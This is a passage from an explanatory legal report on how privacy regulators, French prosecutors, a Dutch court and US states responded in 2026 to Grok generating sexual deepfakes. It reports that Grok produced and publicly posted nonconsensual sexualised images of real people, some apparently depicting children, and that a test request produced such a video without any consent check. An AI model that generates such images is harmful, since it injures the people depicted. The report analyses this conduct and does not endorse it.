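Fairness depends partly on what people would expect. Dufresne found that people who post a holiday photograph or a professional portrait would not expect a stranger to use Grok to turn it into a sexual image.

Data protection by design requires a company to build in safeguards from the start. X and xAI told Dufresne that they already had filters, moderation and rules against this material. He found that they could probably have prevented the abuse by building stronger safeguards before launch, at comparable cost and without giving up the image feature.

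An impact assessment is a written analysis that a company must complete before it begins high-risk processing. Canadian law did not require one, but Dufresne examined those the companies had made, and they are some of the best evidence in any of the Grok cases:

- X assessed the image model that Grok adopted in December 2024, but did not update the document to cover its July 2025 replacement until March 2026, after the scandal.
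- xAI assessed Grok in general but not the public account. It argued that the account merely gave people another way to reach existing services. Dufresne replied that the account's pictures went to everyone who could see the thread, which made the effect on privacy different.
- xAI foresaw that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes a "low" risk. It did not consider that large numbers of users might make them.

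Ofcom and the European Commission are asking a similar question about X's risk assessments. The Canadian findings suggest that X and xAI had not thought carefully about this risk, but they do not prove a breach in Europe, where the laws require different documents.

Children's data needs more protection under all these laws. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Reddit £14.47 million for failing to protect children's data. The fine became final in December 2026 when Reddit withdrew its appeal, according to *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn* (Wraight, 2026).

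### What regulators can order

An authority enforcing the GDPR can warn a company, order it to change how it processes data, stop the processing or have data erased. It can also fine the company up to 4% of worldwide turnover for breaching basic principles such as lawfulness and fairness, and up to 2% for failures of design or impact assessment. These percentages are based on the turnover of the whole corporate group. SpaceX became the parent of the group that owns X and xAI on 2 February 2026, so its revenue probably counts too.

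The British powers are similar. The ICO can demand information, assess a company's practices and issue enforcement notices that require changes. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Dufresne has much weaker powers. He can investigate and make recommendations but cannot issue orders, and he used the Grok case to ask for that power and the power to impose penalties, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

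### The cases

| Authority | Opened | Directed at | Scope | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 11 April 2025 | X's Dublin company | Training Grok on EU users' public posts | Open |
| Italy | Warning published 8 January 2026 | Users of deepfake services | Lawful basis and transparency | Warning only |
| Canada | 15 January 2026 | X and xAI | Consent and appropriate use of personal information | Breaches found on 11 June; promises under review |
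| Brazil | 20 January 2026 | X | Safeguards, removal of images and impact assessment | No final decision announced |
| Britain | 3 February 2026 | X's Dublin company and xAI | Grok's development and deployment | Open |
| Ireland | 17 February 2026 | X's Dublin company | Sexual images made with Grok on X | Open |

In January Dufresne widened his existing investigation into X's use of Canadians' data to train AI, and opened another into xAI. In June he concluded that both companies had broken the rules on consent and on the appropriate use of personal information. He recommended that they suspend Grok's image tool on all their products until they could show that their safeguards worked.

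They promised Dufresne annual independent audits, proactive monitoring and quarterly reports with statistics, but rejected his conclusions and refused to suspend the tool. He therefore classed the complaint as well-founded but unresolved. A company that refused the same demand from the Irish or British regulator could face a binding order.

xAI told Dufresne that on 8 January, the day X put image generation by Grok's public account behind a paywall, it also stopped the account from answering requests for sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. It said it extended these measures to the rest of Grok on 14 January. If that is right, the first change probably explains why AI Forensics found that the share of such images had already fallen before X announced its restrictions. Dufresne still considered the response too slow, because the companies had known of the problem since 28 December. X claimed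 that its measures had halved Grok's violations, but the baseline was unclear. xAI provided no figures for the standalone app.

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, had been running its own tests of Grok before it received several of the complaints, according to MPF, Senacon and ANPD. In a joint recommendation in January, the ANPD, prosecutors and the consumer authority also asked X for an impact assessment of Grok's image generation, and the ANPD opened a formal proceeding, according to *The Grok case in Brazil* (Moraes). On 11 February the ANPD and the consumer authority ordered X to fix every version of Grok and to document within five business days that the fixes worked, Digital Policy Alert reported. *Brazil’s probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* (Figueiredo, 2026) described the evidence X had provided by April as largely "self-declaratory".

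Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, adopted its warning on 18 December 2025, before the surge, and published it on 8 January 2026. The warning is formally addressed to people and companies that use AI tools such as Grok, and only reminds providers of their design duties. It prohibits nothing, although the Garante reserved the right to go further. This is milder than some coverage implied. Reuters' *Italy’s privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content* (2026) described the warning as directed at both users and providers.

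The Irish and British investigations differ in scope. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), X's lead data protection regulator in the EU, is examining the lawful basis for processing personal data, compliance with the general principles of processing, data protection by design and impact assessment. Privacy International describes the DPC's inquiry as one into xAI, but the announcement by the Data Protection Commission (2026) names only X's Dublin company and concerns Grok's functions within X, so the standalone Grok app may fall outside it. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) named xAI as well, and said it would examine the companies' legal bases, design choices and safeguards. It stressed that it had not reached a view on whether either company had broken the law.

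### Could a regulator withdraw or delete a model?

Italy's Garante had already used data protection law to restrict chatbots nationally, with urgent orders against the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). Both orders, like the later one against Clothoff, limited the use of Italian users' data. Such an order can make a service unlawful in one country, but it leaves the model intact and available elsewhere.

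An EU or British regulator could probably restrict Grok's image tool in the same way, and Dufresne's recommendation shows what the order might look like. The order would have to be proportionate. Grok has many harmless uses, so a regulator could defend a limit on altering photographs of real people more easily than a ban on the chatbot. In July 2026 the Garante made a narrow order of this kind against a user, barring a broadcaster from further processing a journalist's data in AI-altered clips. It imposed no fine, according to PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30 day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes* (2026).

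Regulators have also stopped companies from training models on personal data. In 2024 the DPC went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and dropped the case within weeks when X agreed to limit that use permanently, according to Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*. That July, the ANPD prohibited Meta from using Brazilians' data for AI and set a daily fine for noncompliance, as Prensa Latina's *Brazil bans Meta from using user data for AI systems* reported. Both measures affected future training but did not require the companies to remove what finished models had already learned.

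Regulators may also be able to order a company to delete a model, which is much more drastic. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 that an authority might order a company to erase a whole training dataset, or even the model, if lesser measures would not work. In the United States, a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. The ANPD's investigation report, *Relatório de Instrução* (2026), proposed more conventional remedies against ByteDance, TikTok's owner: fines and the deletion of personal data, backed by a daily penalty.

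The fake images would be a weak reason for deleting Grok's model, because the unlawful act lies mostly in how the model is used. Grok can alter a person's photo even if it was never trained on a picture of them, so erasing their data from the training set would not protect them. Better safeguards would protect them, and the GDPR lets an authority order a company to bring its processing into compliance in a specified way. The authority could set the result that Grok must achieve and let xAI choose between retraining the model and filtering its output.

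The older Irish inquiry could more plausibly lead to deletion of the model, because it concerns whether X lawfully trained Grok on users' posts. The DPC would still have to show that erasing the relevant data, or ending its use, was not enough.

A company could also challenge such an order in court. A year after fining TikTok €530 million, the DPC was reconsidering its ban on the company's data transfers because of a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

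### Is privacy law a poor fit?

Privacy investigations are often slow. The Garante's ChatGPT case took 19 months, from the technical fault that prompted it in March 2023 to the decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024). Its Replika case took 26 months from the first urgent order to *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), which the company then challenged in court. The DPC's inquiry into Grok's training, announced by the Data Protection Commission (2025), has been open for almost 20 months.

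Dufresne finished the Grok case in under five months, while Ofcom and the European Commission had not published even provisional findings after more than ten, although they enforce laws written for online platforms. He treated the matter as pressing and covered both companies in one report. It probably also helped that he had no fine or order to defend in court. The delay seems to come more from the care a regulator must take before heavily sanctioning a company that can afford to fight back than from privacy law.

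Regulators can also get quick results without a formal decision. In November 2026, after a request from the DPC, X stopped training its models on information about other people that its Grok Bot agent had gathered (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, 2026). By 4 December, after weeks of talks, several companies had promised not to train models on users' private messages (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). In October the ICO said that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026).

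The DPC and the ICO have not announced a comparable result on fake images. A company may lose less by giving up a source of training data than by restricting a popular feature. The DPC also advises companies before they launch products, but its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes that process as voluntary.

The other part of the objection is that privacy law misdescribes the harm, since "unlawful processing" doesn't convey the sexual humiliation of a woman whose colleague circulates a fake nude. But privacy law has practical advantages, because the regulator doesn't have to prove publication or intent, and the GDPR requires the company to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Canadian and Brazilian officials similarly demanded proof, refusing to accept assurances that the safeguards worked. *X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls the ICO's investigation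 arguably a more straightforward path than Ofcom's.

Data protection law does not cover images of wholly invented children, and fines go to the state, so Anna would have to sue for compensation herself. A High Court claim against xAI by the British Labour MP Jess Asato may show how hard that is. It tests whether a developer is liable for sexualised images its users generate (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*).

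## French prosecutors and Dutch courts, from February 2026

While regulators in London, Brussels and Dublin were sending X questions, French police searched its Paris office and a Dutch foundation took it to court. French prosecutors can ask a court to imprison a company's managers for their part in spreading the images. Ofcom can also prosecute senior managers, though for failures such as not complying with its information requests. Dutch civil judges cannot punish anyone, but they can order a company to change what it does. In March 2026, five weeks after the foundation asked for a hearing, a judge in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands.

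### The Paris investigation

French prosecutors began investigating X in early 2025, about a year before the image scandal, because of complaints from members of parliament, according to Morales (2026), in *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*. They first suspected the company of abusing its algorithms and extracting data fraudulently. Musk denied this in July 2025 and called the case a "politically motivated criminal investigation" (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

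Prosecutors could respond quickly to Grok's pictures because that case was already open. On 2 January 2026, two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, alerted them to thousands of sexual deepfakes on X. Prosecutors said they had added the matter to the existing investigation, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. They said the offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine.

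On 3 February French police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency. By then the case also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and the alleged promotion of far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). A search can give investigators documents that the company did not select. Ofcom, by contrast, has announced only information requests and its own tests.

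News reports in March described a further suspicion that somebody had encouraged the controversy to raise the company's value. X announced record engagement on 6 January, while the pictures were multiplying. But a scandal on a social network would probably increase engagement anyway, so the high engagement does not show that anyone planned it.

Prosecutors summoned Musk and other managers for questioning in April, but Musk did not appear on the 20th. The prosecutors wanted to ask about the original suspicions and complicity in distributing CSAM, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Musk has said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok.

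On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, led by investigating judges. They are independent of the prosecutors, look for evidence on both sides and decide whether anyone should stand trial. The prosecutor asked them to place X.AI Holdings, X Corp, xAI, Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, under "formal investigation". This is a more serious step in France than in an Ofcom case, because it requires serious or consistent evidence that a named suspect may have taken part in the offence, but it is not a finding of guilt. Musk cannot prevent it by staying away, because the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect.

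In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. She did so in a book due out on 2 September, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). Her call suggests the judges had not yet done what prosecutors asked for in May. The book may help Musk's lawyers if they want to portray the case as political. The investigation was still running in early December, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

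### What would make a company or manager guilty

Under the French Penal Code, a company is criminally liable only for offences that one of its governing bodies or representatives committed on its behalf. Prosecutors therefore have to identify people whose conduct and state of mind they can prove, even to convict only the company. A court can convict those people as well.

An accomplice knowingly helps another person to prepare or commit an offence, or instructs them to commit it. In the CSAM part of the case, that person would be a user who had Grok produce an illegal picture and put it on X. French courts generally look for a positive act of assistance, so failing to stop the user would probably not be enough.

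Prosecutors' best evidence probably concerns the days just after Christmas. Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had known of the problem since 28 December, and X added its photo-editing feature the next day. If prosecutors can show that a particular manager knew users were making sexual images of children and still decided to keep the tool running, they have a plausible case of complicity. The case is much weaker if the manager knew only that people misuse image tools. xAI's own risk assessment, which rated sexual deepfakes a low risk, could help either side, because it shows that somebody had considered the danger but didn't expect it to be common.

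Musk's "literally zero" remark is a defence that he did not know, but it covers only naked images, and Grok's sexualised pictures of children were often not nude. Internal messages would be better evidence of what he knew. If they also showed that somebody had encouraged the controversy to raise the company's value, prosecutors could point to a motive and would find intent much easier to prove.

For fake images of adults, prosecutors might not need complicity. The French offence covers making such an image known to others, and Grok's own account posted many of them, so prosecutors could argue that the company was the publisher. They would still have to show that a responsible person had the necessary intent, which is difficult when no employee saw the images before they appeared.

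Yaccarino left X in July 2025, more than five months before the surge, so any case against her is more likely than one against Musk to depend on the older suspicions about algorithms and data.

### Who could sue in Amsterdam

Offlimits is a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse. According to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026), it sued with the support of Fonds Slachtofferhulp, a victim support fund, after concluding that regulators were moving too slowly. Offlimits wrote to X and xAI on 4 February, received no answer, and applied for a hearing on 19 February. The court heard the case on 12 March and ruled two weeks later.

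Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's shared interests. Offlimits had a non-profit purpose and asked for no damages, so the Amsterdam District Court (2026) applied less strict conditions and did not require it to name victims or show how many it represented. This means a foundation can sue to prevent a picture that Anna, from the earlier example, can't sue over because she has never seen it.

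The companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate a settlement, which Dutch law requires. The judge rejected this, noting that the companies had replied only on 6 March, well after Offlimits served its summons.

An individual's case can be slower and narrower. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reported that British MP Jess Asato filed her claim against xAI in June, then asked for an order to stop Grok from generating sexualized images of her. SpaceX's AI subsidiary filed its defence in November, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

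### What the judge had to decide

Offlimits used summary proceedings, in which a judge can grant a provisional order if the claimant has an urgent interest and the claim is likely enough to succeed in a full trial. The companies agreed that Grok should not produce CSAM or fake nudes without consent, so the dispute was about whether their safeguards worked.

Their lawyers had "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted such images. But on 9 March, the day they met Offlimits, the foundation used Grok to generate a sexualised video of a real person without any check on consent. Its test images of a fictional girl were less clear legally, and the judge did not settle their status, but thought that they also cast doubt on the safeguards.

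The companies' own statements also counted against them. They said it was impossible to generate CSAM with Grok, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. The measures they described covered Grok on X and its website but apparently not the standalone app. When they repeated Offlimits' prompts, Grok on X refused, but they had not tested prompts that mentioned an underage person because that is illegal. The law against making such images does make it harder for developers to test their safeguards, but the judge's point was only that a company that had not run the tests could not be so certain of the result.

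The judge relied on the GDPR for fake nudes of real people and, for CSAM, on a general rule of Dutch tort law against conduct that society considers improper. That rule also applies when the child is invented, so the order covers images that data protection law does not.

The companies argued again that the user makes the picture and Grok is only a tool. The judge held that this did not matter for an injunction, because xAI controlled what Grok could do and so was the right party to prevent the images, whether or not it was also liable for them. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether a developer is liable for images its users make, a question that has made many of the other cases difficult.

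### The order and its daily penalties

The court made separate orders against the three companies.

| Company | What the judge prohibited | Scope | Penalty cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Generating or distributing sexual images that undress people without their express consent | People living in the Netherlands | €10 million for both xAI bans |
| xAI | Producing, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing CSAM made with Grok | Acts in the Netherlands | Same cap |
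| X Corp (Texas) | Offering Grok on X while Grok breaks the ban on undressing | People living in the Netherlands | €10 million |
| X's Dublin company | Offering Grok on X while Grok breaks either ban | As in the two xAI bans | €10 million |

Each company must also explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. The penalty for a breach is €100,000 for each day or part of a day, payable to Offlimits. Unlike a fine for past conduct, it is owed only if a company disobeys the order. The judge pointed out that the companies would never have to pay if their safeguards worked as well as they claimed.

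The court could act within weeks mainly because the judge needed only reasonable doubt about whether the abuse had stopped, and the companies had to dispel it. Ofcom, by contrast, has to prove that X broke a duty and justify any fine. The order is provisional, so a full trial could still reach the opposite result.

xAI could fairly complain that the order holds it to a standard that it says is technically impossible. Read literally, a single prohibited picture could cost it €100,000. But the order leaves it free to choose its own method, and it could remove most of the risk by having Grok refuse all sexualised edits of real people.

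Offlimits and the European Audiovisual Observatory both describe the penalty cap as €10 million, but the judgment applies it to each company, so the total could reach €30 million. By August, SpaceX had set aside more than $350 million, about ten times that total, for probable litigation costs of all kinds (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). A company would reach its cap after 100 days, and Offlimits would then have to return to court to seek further penalties. Offlimits also has to find the breaches itself, and under Dutch law a claim to a penalty expires six months after it falls due.

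In the Dutch original, the Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026) made two drafting errors. Its orders requiring X Corp and the Dublin company to report on their compliance refer to the wrong clauses. The intended meaning is clear, but a company could use the mistake to contest a penalty for poor reporting.

The order took effect immediately, so an appeal would not automatically suspend it. Dutch appeal courts review summary orders, as the Gerechtshof Amsterdam (2026) did on 10 March in a case between Meta and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. In the Grok case, no appeal, penalty payment or written confirmation of compliance appears to have become public by early December. X had already restricted Grok in January, so it is hard to say how much the order changed beyond that.

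### Speed, proof and reach

The Dutch injunction took five weeks from the application. French prosecutors acted on Grok's images even sooner and searched X's office a month later, but they may not get a result that binds the company for years. Most of the difference comes from what Offlimits and the prosecutors have to prove. Offlimits used a few test images to show that the problem probably still existed. Prosecutors have to prove, to the criminal standard, what particular people knew and intended.

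Dutch judges could hear the case against foreign companies largely because of the companies' privacy policies. X's policy makes the Dublin company responsible for Dutch users' data, and xAI's European policy makes xAI responsible for Dutch residents' data. The GDPR lets people sue the company responsible for their data where they live. The court also took jurisdiction over the remaining claims against the American companies because the claims were closely connected, but held that it could not rule on X Corp's distribution of wholly invented images outside the Netherlands.

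Offlimits (2026) goes further, arguing that the order applies worldwide because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. The order protects only residents of the Netherlands, but the practical argument is good. X's January geoblock would not satisfy the ban on undressing because it depended on the user's location, and a user in Brazil can upload a photograph of someone in Utrecht. xAI also has no obvious way to tell which faces belong to Dutch residents, so the safest course is to apply the restriction everywhere.

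Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reported that the ruling could set a precedent in Europe. Courts elsewhere in the EU could follow the Dutch court's reasoning on the GDPR, but an organisation bringing a claim would also need a national rule that let it sue without naming victims.

French prosecutors have more coercive power, though it is strongest inside France. Police could search X's office because it was in Paris. Arresting Musk in the United States would need American cooperation. That looks unlikely, because the case has added to tensions between the US and Europe over technology companies and free speech. A warrant could still make it risky for Musk to travel to France or the rest of the EU. SpaceX also warned investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it might lose access to some markets because of inquiries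 into sexually abusive AI images.

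## American consumer protection and child safety law, January to November 2026

X and xAI are American companies, so a US court could order them to change Grok without the doubts about its reach that complicate the French and Dutch cases. But the United States has no national regulator like Ofcom and no federal privacy law like the GDPR, so enforcement fell mostly to state attorneys general. They wrote letters and opened investigations in January 2026, but no state sued until ten months later.

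A coalition of fifteen consumer groups had already urged American enforcement offices on 15 August 2025 to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, which an xAI employee had said could "do nudity". The groups repeated their request on 5 January in the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). According to that letter, in August the tool had been part of a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use photographs of real people. By January, users could simply ask the Grok account on X for images.

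### Letters from the states

On 14 January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI over Grok's sexual images, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported. X announced its restrictions on the Grok account the same day, and Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites section 1708.86 of the state's Civil Code, which lets people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, and two parts of the Penal Code, which cover CSAM and the distribution of intimate images without consent. It also cites the Unfair Competition Law, which David Chiu had used against nudify sites. Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating or publishing such images and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation.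 Like Indonesia's rule on facilitation, the second demand avoided the question of who had made a picture. His demand concerning children extended to AI-generated images of anyone who appears to be under 18.

xAI had five days to confirm what it was doing. Missing the deadline would not have been an offence in itself, because only a court could order the company to comply. The letter's main legal value is that xAI could no longer deny knowing about the problem, which matters to a claim of aiding and abetting. On 23 November, Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, wrote that there had been no update on California's investigation since January.

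Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, also opened an investigation. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X's AI Chatbot*, she asked residents who believed Grok had harmed them to file complaints. Mayes can sue without a victim, but named people would make a case much more vivid to a jury than estimates of how many images Grok produced.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote jointly to xAI, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). They represented 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* sets out what they wanted xAI to explain:

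- how it would ensure that Grok could no longer create intimate images without consent, or CSAM
- how it would remove the images that already existed
- what it would do about the users who had made them
- how it would let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content

The demand for user control went beyond what the criminal law required, because it would let people refuse harmless edits too. Such control would help someone who posts her own photographs on X, but it would do little for Anna, from the earlier example, whose portrait came from her employer's website.

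The attorneys general accepted that xAI's recent measures seemed to have reduced the number of images, and asked for assurance that the measures would last. They recognised that other AI services had similar problems, but thought Grok deserved special attention because of evidence that it had promoted and facilitated the public spread of the images, according to *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. The Washington State Attorney General quoted their warning that this ability appeared to be "a feature, not a bug". In a statement, Pennsylvania's attorney general argued that companies should install safeguards before they release such tools, and compared waiting for harm to putting up guardrails after a car crash.

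### The consumer protection suits

Baltimore sued first, eight months before any state. The city's lawyers called it the largest city to sue xAI over deepfakes attributed to Grok, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits on 23 November. Both states had signed the January letter, and both hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

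| Plaintiff | Filed | Court | Law | Main allegation of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 24 March 2026 | Baltimore City Circuit Court | City consumer protection law | Promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant |
| Virginia | 23 November 2026 | State court in Richmond | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Falsely claimed to have safeguards against harmful sexualised images |
| Oregon | 23 November 2026 | Multnomah County Circuit Court | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Misrepresented Grok's safety features and hid known risks |

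The City of Baltimore (2026) distinguishes between SpaceX, xAI and X Corp. in its complaint. Oregon similarly sued SpaceX, X Corp. and two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies, the successors to xAI. Suing the whole group should make it harder for one company to blame another that is not in court.

The two states allege that the weak safeguards were deliberate. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote that they "were not a failure but a feature", intended to win users for a chatbot that lagged behind its competitors. According to the Associated Press in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia cites as evidence that xAI had marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other systems refused, and that its published instructions told the model to assume that users had good intentions. Virginia also alleges that most major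 developers had designed their products not to make sexualised images of people. It argues that xAI only made the abuse profitable when it restricted image generation to paying subscribers.

In its complaint, Oregon lists protections that it calls standard in the industry, according to Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. They include adequate pre-release testing by people who try to make a system misbehave, filters on requests and results, independent evaluations, and monitoring of users' attempts to bypass restrictions. Oregon also calls some of the companies' practices "unconscionable", a claim about how they treated people that does not depend on a false statement.

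The legal claims, however, depend mostly on what the companies told the public. X had a "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation, and xAI's rules also prohibited it. Virginia also alleges that X's January announcements were false or misleading, because people could still make sexualised images of others through Grok's app and website.

The two parts of the theory are in tension, because if xAI openly advertised its permissiveness, its lawyers can ask why anybody believed that Grok was strict. The states have a good answer, at least about children, because a customer who expects "spicy" content showing adults does not expect CSAM. For adults, they can argue that people understood the mode to cover only consensual or invented images. The claim about January is harder to prove, because X's statement that it had stopped the public Grok account from editing photographs of real people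 may have been literally true. Virginia would have to persuade the court that ordinary readers understood X to mean Grok as a whole.

The people allegedly deceived may also not be the people harmed. Jones said he was seeking justice for the millions of Virginians with X accounts whom the company had misled. Anna may never have had an account or read any of X's promises, so a court might not count her among the people X wronged. An injunction could still protect her by requiring changes to Grok itself.

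### Money, evidence and the company's reply

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, the same amount that Chiu sought from the nudify sites. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Counting one for each of a million account holders would bring it to $2.5 billion, but counting one for each of 20 misleading statements would bring it to $50,000. Oregon says its claim exceeds $1 million and will propose a penalty per violation at trial. Both states also want an injunction and the company's allegedly ill-gotten gains, and Oregon has demanded a jury trial.

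Both complaints rely heavily on journalists' investigations. That is enough to start a case, but the states will probably need internal messages to prove that weak safeguards were a commercial choice. They can demand those messages during litigation. The risk assessments that the Canadian privacy commissioner examined would also help.

X Corp and xAI together sent the police 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon treats the increase as evidence about Grok's safeguards. This evidence is less persuasive than it looks, because X's reports also cover pictures that people upload, and a company that improves its detection will report more even if the amount of abuse has not changed.

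In its reply, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". It said the people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to defeat its safeguards, which it had promptly tightened. It also said it now screens every request before Grok makes an image and checks every image afterwards.

SpaceXSI's claim about determined abusers does not fit January well. About half of the late-December sample that AI Forensics studied showed people in minimal clothing, and it seems unlikely that users had to defeat a safeguard to make images that common. The claim is more plausible for explicit images and CSAM, which were much rarer. SpaceXSI's claim to have responded "promptly" is also doubtful, since the Canadian commissioner considered the response too slow.

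### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images without consent, has applied since May 2025. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a "flurry" of federal prosecutions under it in July and noted serious questions about some of the cases.

The crime fits Anna's colleague much better than it fits xAI. Prosecutors could argue that xAI published the pictures posted by Grok's own account, but they would have the same difficulty as French prosecutors in proving that the company did so knowingly.

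The 48-hour removal duty, in force since May 2026, covers public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business. The person pictured, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC can seek civil penalties from platforms that fail to comply. The agency's advice to the public, reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), lists deepfakes among the images covered, which shows that it reads the act's ambiguous wording on forgeries to include them.

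The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, according to Newsroom America. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how people could report a platform that had missed the deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the act by early December. A lawsuit would need a valid request, a missed deadline and evidence of both, so six months without one is not surprising. But a warning letter is not a finding of breach and carries no penalty, so we don't yet know how the duty affects reluctant platforms.

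Even vigorous enforcement would barely affect a developer. As in Britain, the duty does not cover a fake that Anna's colleague makes in the standalone Grok app and keeps to himself. If he posts it on X, X must remove it after she asks, but xAI does not have to stop Grok from making another. If he then posts a new picture, she has to find it and send another request, because it is not an identical copy of the first.

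Removal is also a poor remedy for a system that posts as many images as Grok did. Oregon, using an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, says Grok posted about 190 sexualised images a minute during the surge. At that rate, it would have posted nearly 550,000 more during one 48-hour deadline. Many were probably lawful, but each victim of the others would have had to discover a picture before the law could help.

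Laws that focus on the publication of fake nudes suit AI developers. News From The States reported that xAI, which has sued to overturn Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, said in that case that it did not object to the state outlawing the distribution of fake nudes.

### Child abuse law and the users

SpaceXSI wants the authorities to prosecute users, and federal prosecutors had begun charging users of other image tools before the Grok scandal. In May 2024 they announced charges against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of invented children, but they did not charge the model's developer. They used a law against obscene images of minors because obscenity has no free-speech protection, which made the *Ashcroft* ruling less of an obstacle. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the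 images at home but allowed the charges of producing and distributing them to continue.

Cases like this often start with a company's report. Federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. It does not require them to search for CSAM. According to Oregon, xAI has submitted more than 135,000 reports since 2025, but fewer than 13,500 were initially usable, and the rest lacked information investigators needed. If that is right, xAI's incomplete reports have made it harder to prosecute the people it blames.

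A court order forcing companies to search for CSAM could also make offenders harder to prosecute. In September 2025 the FTC settled with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, over its failure to block CSAM. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argued in *The Trump FTC's War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (Techdirt, 2025) that the settlement endangered prosecutions. American courts accept evidence from a company's voluntary searches because the constitutional limits on searches bind the government, not private firms. If the government compels the search, a defendant can argue that the company was acting for the government and needed a warrant.

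The risk is real, but the article's headline that offenders "will walk free" is too certain, because courts sometimes admit evidence that investigators obtained in good faith. Virginia and Oregon could reduce the risk by asking for an order that specifies results, as Offlimits did in Amsterdam.

The Aylo settlement also shows that the FTC can use its general consumer protection powers in cases about abuse images, so it could presumably bring a case like Virginia's against xAI without using the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

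### How far Section 230 reaches
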